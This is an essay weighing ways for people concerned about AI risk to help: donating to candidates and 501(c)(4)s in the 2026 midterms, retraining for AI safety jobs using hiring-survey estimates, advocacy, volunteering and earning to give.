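AI-linked committees have spent heavily on candidates who lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.

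Democrats did very well across the country, which makes it harder to credit the safety side's wins to money. Public First spent $600,000 opposing the incumbent whom Rutinel beat, and Larsen's super PAC had earlier spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. Those sums may have mattered, especially in the primary. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa from candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money, so Rutinel might have won in November without any help.

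Public opinion may have mattered more than either side's spending. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes voters' anger about data centres as a force in several important races. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives candidates a reason to support regulation even without donations.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both AI networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. The networks seem to have decided that general elections were a poor use of their money, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact can sway voters in primaries but has little average effect in general elections. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI, in a North Carolina primary that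 NDTV Profit says she won narrowly. This is probably the best example of a race that pro-safety money decided, though the close result alone can't prove it.

Politicians who win may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Safety donors could be disappointed in the same way. The risk is smaller with someone like Wiener or Rutinel, who had fought for an AI law before asking for donations.

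By the end of the elections, the safety side no longer lacked money for politics. Groups favouring safety rules had already spent nearly $28 million on elections by late June, while their opponents had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Industry still has a huge advantage in lobbying, which continues between elections.

### The five-times estimate

People recommending political gifts often repeat Zach Stein-Perlman's estimate that the best ones do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, wrote in an October 2025 comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that some opportunities to give to politicians and political committees "seem 5x as impactful". He gave no calculation and didn't name the opportunities. He invited US permanent residents who might give at least $20,000 to contact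 him privately.

Stein-Perlman knows more about these gifts than most donors do, and there are good reasons not to publish a list of favoured politicians. But the figure describes opportunities he had picked out, so it is weak evidence about a candidate chosen from a news story. Someone with $1,000 is also well below the level at which he offered advice. However, hard money limits mean that much of his advice must concern gifts of $3,500 or $7,000, and smaller donors could copy those gifts if they knew where to send them.

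The earlier example gives a rough test of the estimate. If electing a candidate who would otherwise have lost costs $3.2 million, the estimate is right only if the victory does as much good as $16 million spent by the best 501(c)(4). That would fund more than eleven years of lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation at its recent rate. A victory could be that valuable if the candidate would write the main federal AI law and stay in Congress for a decade, but this is hard to believe of a reliable supporter who would be one vote among 435. If electing the candidate costs $16 million, the victory has to do as much good as $80 million spent by the best 501(c)(4).

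The estimate is also more than a year old. Stein-Perlman made it about three weeks before Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns, and before AI groups on both sides spent well over $100 million on the elections. The best early opportunities of 2025 have passed, but new ones should appear as candidates prepare for 2028. Leading the Future has said it will keep spending, so future candidates who support AI safety are likely to need donations.

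A donor who halves Stein-Perlman's figure would still prefer a well-chosen candidate to a 501(c)(4). Neither gift is tax-deductible, so tax doesn't favour either one. But the estimate is not a reason to prefer an ordinary candidate who has merely said something sensible about AI.

### Disclosure, careers and backlash

Campaigns must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total, and anyone can search the records online. Campaigns usually don't list smaller gifts themselves, but ActBlue, the platform most Democrats use, itemises even tiny donations in its filings. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are more private. Public First Action, for instance, doesn't have to name its donors under federal election law. This means voters can't see who is paying for the group's campaigns, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*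 criticises AI safety groups for this.

A public donation could hurt someone who later wants a government job, particularly under a president from the other party. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes the dilemma this creates for people who understand AI safety. If they all give to politicians who support it, fewer of them may be able to work in government. If none of them gives, those politicians have to face hostile super PACs without help from the people who care most.

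The risk varies widely with the donor's career plans. A software engineer with no plans to enter politics has little reason to think that anyone will look up a $1,000 donation, or care. A student hoping for a job in the White House has much more to lose, and giving $1,000 to one candidate is unlikely to be worth even a small chance of missing out on that job. Giving to candidates from both parties may reduce the damage, because it makes the donor look like someone who cares about one issue. People who want to keep their names off the record can volunteer instead.

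Donations can also hurt the candidate. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy, ran in a Democratic primary in Oregon. A group funded by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him, but he lost. Many local voters resented the spending, and some of his supporters think it lost him votes.

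Hard money probably provokes less anger, because it comes from many people and the candidate controls how the campaign spends it. But if most of a candidate's donors work for AI companies in San Francisco, an opponent can use that in an advertisement too. A $500 donation from a teacher who lives in the district avoids this problem and may help the campaign more than $500 from an Anthropic engineer.

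## Surveys and hiring evidence: giving money compared with giving time

People who worry about AI can also give time, by changing career or trying to persuade others. Leaders of effective altruism organisations have often said in surveys that they need good staff more than donations. If they're right, someone who gives $5,000 a year might do more good by applying for a job at one of these organisations.

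### What leaders would want in exchange for a hire

The careers charity 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). Most came from 17 organisations that included MIRI, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. The charity asked them how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years.

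The median answer was $250,000 for a junior employee and $1 million for a senior one, or about $83,000 and $333,000 a year. The averages were far higher, at $1.2 million and $7.6 million, because a few answers were very large.

These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and many people probably answered quickly. Many gave the ratio the wrong way round on one of the trickier questions. The question about hires also didn't mention the salary an organisation would save by losing someone, so two leaders who valued an employee equally could have given different answers. Leaders were also valuing people they had already chosen and trained, which makes those people worth more than a new applicant.

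A high price can also mean that money is plentiful. A leader whose group has more donations than it can use will want a lot of extra money to give up a researcher, even one who is no better than before. Coefficient Giving's expansion could therefore raise these prices without making anyone's work more useful.

The surveys helped spread the idea that the movement was "talent-constrained", meaning short of people rather than money. *The career and the community* (2019) calls the phrase very misleading because it led talented graduates without much work experience to look for jobs they couldn't get. That year, 80,000 Hours added a note to its survey saying it was more useful to name the particular skills that were scarce.

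### How much a successful applicant adds

If a person hadn't taken a job, someone else would usually have done at least part of the work. This problem, called replaceability, resembles displacement between donors.

80,000 Hours emphasised this argument in its early years. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes suggesting that people's direct impact at work is close to zero. The best applicant may be much better than the next one, or the organisation may find nobody else. An applicant who is turned down can also do useful work elsewhere.

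Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about this directly in 2024. It surveyed 25 people at a forum for leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement. Their average answers were:

| What happens | Loss if the person is junior | Loss if the person is senior |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation hires its second choice instead of its first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| The post stays empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
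| Someone equally promising never joins the movement | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

For both junior and senior staff, the values in the first row are about a third of those in the second. So if these leaders are right, someone hired over a decent runner-up adds roughly a third of the value of filling the post.

The figures in the last row cover a whole career, so they are much larger. But they are hard to reconcile with how many newcomers the field turns away. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. If a typical applicant were worth $2 million to the field, turning away the other 2,077 would be a huge loss. The leaders were presumably picturing someone much more promising than a typical applicant.

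The 2024 survey has other weaknesses. Respondents had 30 minutes for all the questions, some found them too difficult, and the answers to each question about hires typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Few of the organisations worked only on AI safety. The leaders also wanted money, and estimated that their organisations could together use another $86 million over the following year before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it did at the time of the survey.

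### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

Recent evidence on AI safety hiring mostly doesn't include estimates of what a hire is worth in money. Conor Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough, except for technical research.

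MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations with money to spend may therefore still reject promising juniors who need a lot of supervision. AI tools could make it even harder for beginners to get hired, as the organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

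Training programmes are producing plenty of junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It reports that experienced operations staff, such as people who can run finance or hiring, are in shorter supply and that few programmes train them. But it relies heavily on what MATS and Coefficient Giving have published, and it found almost no public information about what policy organisations need.

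*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Another employer routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred leaving them empty to risking a bad hire.

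These facts can all be true. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, so 20 applications that look strong may include only one or two strong candidates. Employers may also be too cautious. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

The value of a 671st application depends on which explanation is right. If the organisation already has several good applicants, one more adds almost nothing, but if the post would otherwise stay empty, the right applicant could add the whole value of the job. Applicants can ask how long the post has been open and what the organisation will do if it finds nobody.

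### The $30 million grantmaker

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might well move over $100 million. Six thousand people would each have to give $5,000 to provide $30 million.

But moving $30 million is different from doing $30 million worth of good. The money comes from Good Ventures, which would give some of it away without this employee, and Coefficient Giving says that moving money isn't its ultimate goal. To find what the new grantmaker adds, we have to subtract what would have happened if they had turned the job down.

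Suppose that a dollar granted this year does a dollar's worth of good, and that a dollar held until next year does 80 cents' worth. If the best candidate takes the job and grants $30 million, the result is worth $30 million. If they decline, there are two possibilities:

- The next-best candidate takes the job (80% likely) and grants $25 million this year. The other $5 million waits, so the total is worth $29 million.
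- The post stays empty (20% likely) and all $30 million waits, so the total is worth $24 million.

The average is 0.8 × $29 million + 0.2 × $24 million = $28 million. The best candidate therefore adds $2 million, a fifteenth of the $30 million headline figure.

Coefficient Giving would probably dispute the 80% figure. It says that when a strong candidate declines, it often hires one fewer grantmaker, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied. If the post would certainly have stayed empty otherwise, the candidate adds $6 million.

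The choice of grants matters more than the speed. In the 80% case, the $2 million gain would disappear if the best candidate's grants did about 7% less good per dollar than the example assumes, and would double if they did about 7% more.

One critic asked why the money would go unspent when part-time evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund find well-known groups that could use millions more. Coefficient Giving replied that some of those groups want other funders, some of the extra spending would fall below its funding bar, and some groups are waiting for staff to assess them. It also expected new staff on at least one team to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders for new projects. This work takes longer per dollar than renewing a grant, so a grantmaker who directs $10 million could easily do more good than one who directs $30 million.

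Even $2 million is 400 times a $5,000 gift, so anyone with a real chance at one of these jobs should take it very seriously. Few people have that chance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

### One person with three options

Suppose someone with a few years' experience in an ordinary professional job can give $5,000 a year. Over the next five years, they could keep giving, retrain for a junior job in AI safety, or spend two hours a week on advocacy. The comparison below measures each option in dollars of donations that no other funder offsets by giving less.

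Giving $5,000 a year for five years comes to $25,000. In the earlier example of displacement, a $1,000 gift was worth $600 once the main funder had reacted. At that rate, the $25,000 is worth $15,000.

Retraining takes up the first year, along with that year's $5,000, and has a 10% chance of leading to a job. This is fairly generous, given that MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants and that a fellowship isn't a job, though people can apply to several programmes. If it works, the person stops donating and is worth $89,000 more than the second choice, the average from the 2024 survey. If it fails, they go back to giving for four years, which is worth $12,000. The expected value is:

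0.1 × $89,000 + 0.9 × $12,000 = $19,700

Two hours a week is about 100 hours a year, or 500 over five years. Nobody has measured what an hour of AI advocacy is worth, but if a campaign group would pay $20 for it, the 500 hours are worth $10,000.

Retraining comes out slightly ahead, but the order is fragile:

| What changes | Give | Retrain | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15,000 | $19,700 | $10,000 |
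| The chance of a job is 3% | $15,000 | $14,300 | $10,000 |
| The first choice is worth only $30,000 more than the second | $15,000 | $13,800 | $10,000 |
| Retraining also costs $30,000 in pay that the person would have donated | $15,000 | $1,700 | $10,000 |
| The job is senior | $15,000 | $56,300 | $10,000 |
| No funder offsets the gifts | $25,000 | $26,900 | $10,000 |
| An hour of advocacy is worth $60 | $15,000 | $19,700 | $30,000 |

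Retraining is worthwhile in the first row even with a 4% chance of a job, because someone who doesn't get one loses only a year of giving and then carries on as before.

Lost pay can reverse this. Someone who leaves work for six months might lose $30,000. If they are willing to give up that much for AI safety, they could donate it instead, and at $600 per $1,000 the donation would be worth $18,000. A paid programme reduces the loss. MATS (2026) offers its autumn fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Applying also takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its writer spent 22 hours applying to MATS and didn't get in, which is as much time as eleven weeks of advocacy at two hours a week.

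The result depends even more on which survey answer is used in the formula. Retraining is worth $19,700 using the $89,000 figure, but would be worth over $200,000 using the $2.04 million at which leaders valued a promising junior person joining the movement. Both survey figures come from the same 25 people, which is a good reason not to base a career choice on either.

The person can also combine options. In the first row, giving and advocacy together are worth $25,000, more than retraining, although someone whose retraining failed could go back to doing both. For most people it probably makes sense to keep giving while they take a short course or apply for a few jobs, and to leave paid work only when they have an offer.

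### Advocacy and volunteering

In a May 2026 interview, Todd suggested three things people could do about AI without changing career: donate, spread ideas, and build political support for measures such as a pause in AI development. He did not estimate what an hour spent spreading ideas or building political support achieves.

The value of an hour probably varies enormously. If the Michigan experiment with constituents' calls is any guide, a phone call to an undecided state legislator just before a vote could be worth far more than $60. An hour spent arguing with strangers online may be worth nothing, or do harm if it makes people who worry about AI look unreasonable. An average of $20 or $60 is therefore little help to someone deciding how to spend a particular evening.

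Displacement is less of a concern for advocacy than for giving, since a large funder is very unlikely to cut a grant because a volunteer rang a politician. But the person could instead spend the two hours working overtime. If they earned $40 an hour after tax and donated it, each hour would be worth $24 after displacement, slightly more than the $20 assumed for advocacy.

Volunteering inside an organisation is harder than it sounds, because somebody has to explain the work and check it. One professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* offered to work without pay and still struggled to get in. Someone with two free hours a week can probably help more easily through a group that already has local chapters, such as PauseAI. A specialist may be more useful elsewhere. An accountant, for example, can sort out a small charity's books without learning much about AI first.

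### The case for staying put and giving

Many people can't take an AI safety job. Policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship. People with children or a mortgage may not be able to risk a year without a salary. Others would be bad at the work, or are already doing something valuable, such as nursing.

The number of donors who can switch to working in AI safety is also limited. If 1,000 donors each stopped donating $5,000 a year and competed for the same 50 posts, the field would lose $5 million a year and gain at most 50 staff, and most of those posts would otherwise have gone to someone reasonably good. The field only needs applications from the few donors who would be much better than the current applicants, particularly experienced managers and people who know how government works.

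Someone who moves into AI safety work may still be able to donate, since some of the jobs pay well. A donor who keeps their current job can redirect their money as needs change, while a person who has spent two years learning one research method can't easily change what they work on.

Some donors say that giving also keeps them committed. A person who gives every December has a reason to keep reading about AI, and may be more prepared to act when a suitable job or an important vote comes up. This is plausible, but the evidence is donors' own accounts, and people who lose interest rarely write about it.

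The shortage of staff also limits what donations can achieve. Todd's example of a good use of donations was METR, which he said had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, the projects would take roughly four to seven years to finish. Donations would speed this up only if METR could use them to hire more people, and its founder sees finding excellent people as a bigger obstacle than money.

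### Earning to give

Earning to give means choosing or keeping a job in order to donate much of the income. It requires planning a career around donating, which a $5,000 gift usually doesn't, and the sums can be 10 or 20 times larger.

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses the example of Jeff, a Google engineer who earned $250,000 and gave away $125,000. At the time, a nonprofit chief executive might earn $65,000, so Jeff's donations could pay the salaries of nearly two. The same $125,000 would pay for less in AI safety now. It would cover about 1.4 salaries at Apart Research, or less than 40% of the cost of one of the extra posts that Forethought planned for 2026.

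Even so, giving $125,000 a year for five years is worth $375,000 after displacement, about four times the $89,000 for winning a junior job. Someone in Jeff's position should give up a year of donations to retrain only if they have at least about a 48% chance of getting a senior job in which they would be worth $455,000 more than the second choice. Most people would find it hard to be that confident when 670 others might apply.

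80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that when someone in a high-paying job gives away half their salary, those donations are hard to replace, because the next person to hold the job is unlikely to do the same. It thought other reasons to earn to give were stronger, such as being unusually good at making money and being able to move donations between causes. Since then it has generally put more emphasis on working directly on important problems.

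The growth in funding has weakened the case for earning to give in AI safety, but how much depends on where the money goes. Another $125,000 may do little for a lab that can't find researchers. At a small group that has already found good people, it could pay for most of a year of one person's work. It could also fund five of the $25,000 pilots that EA Funds describes. Someone earning to give has enough at stake to justify asking several organisations whether they lack researchers or the money to hire them.

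AI companies offer some of the best-paid jobs to people with the right skills. 80,000 Hours warned against arguing that taking such a job does no harm, and that the donations are pure gain, because the company would hire somebody else anyway. An engineer who is better than the next candidate speeds up the company's progress, and may also come to share its view of the risks. An employee who thinks that speeding up AI is dangerous has to subtract this harm from the good their donations do, and some of the groups they might most want to support, including METR, won't take their money.
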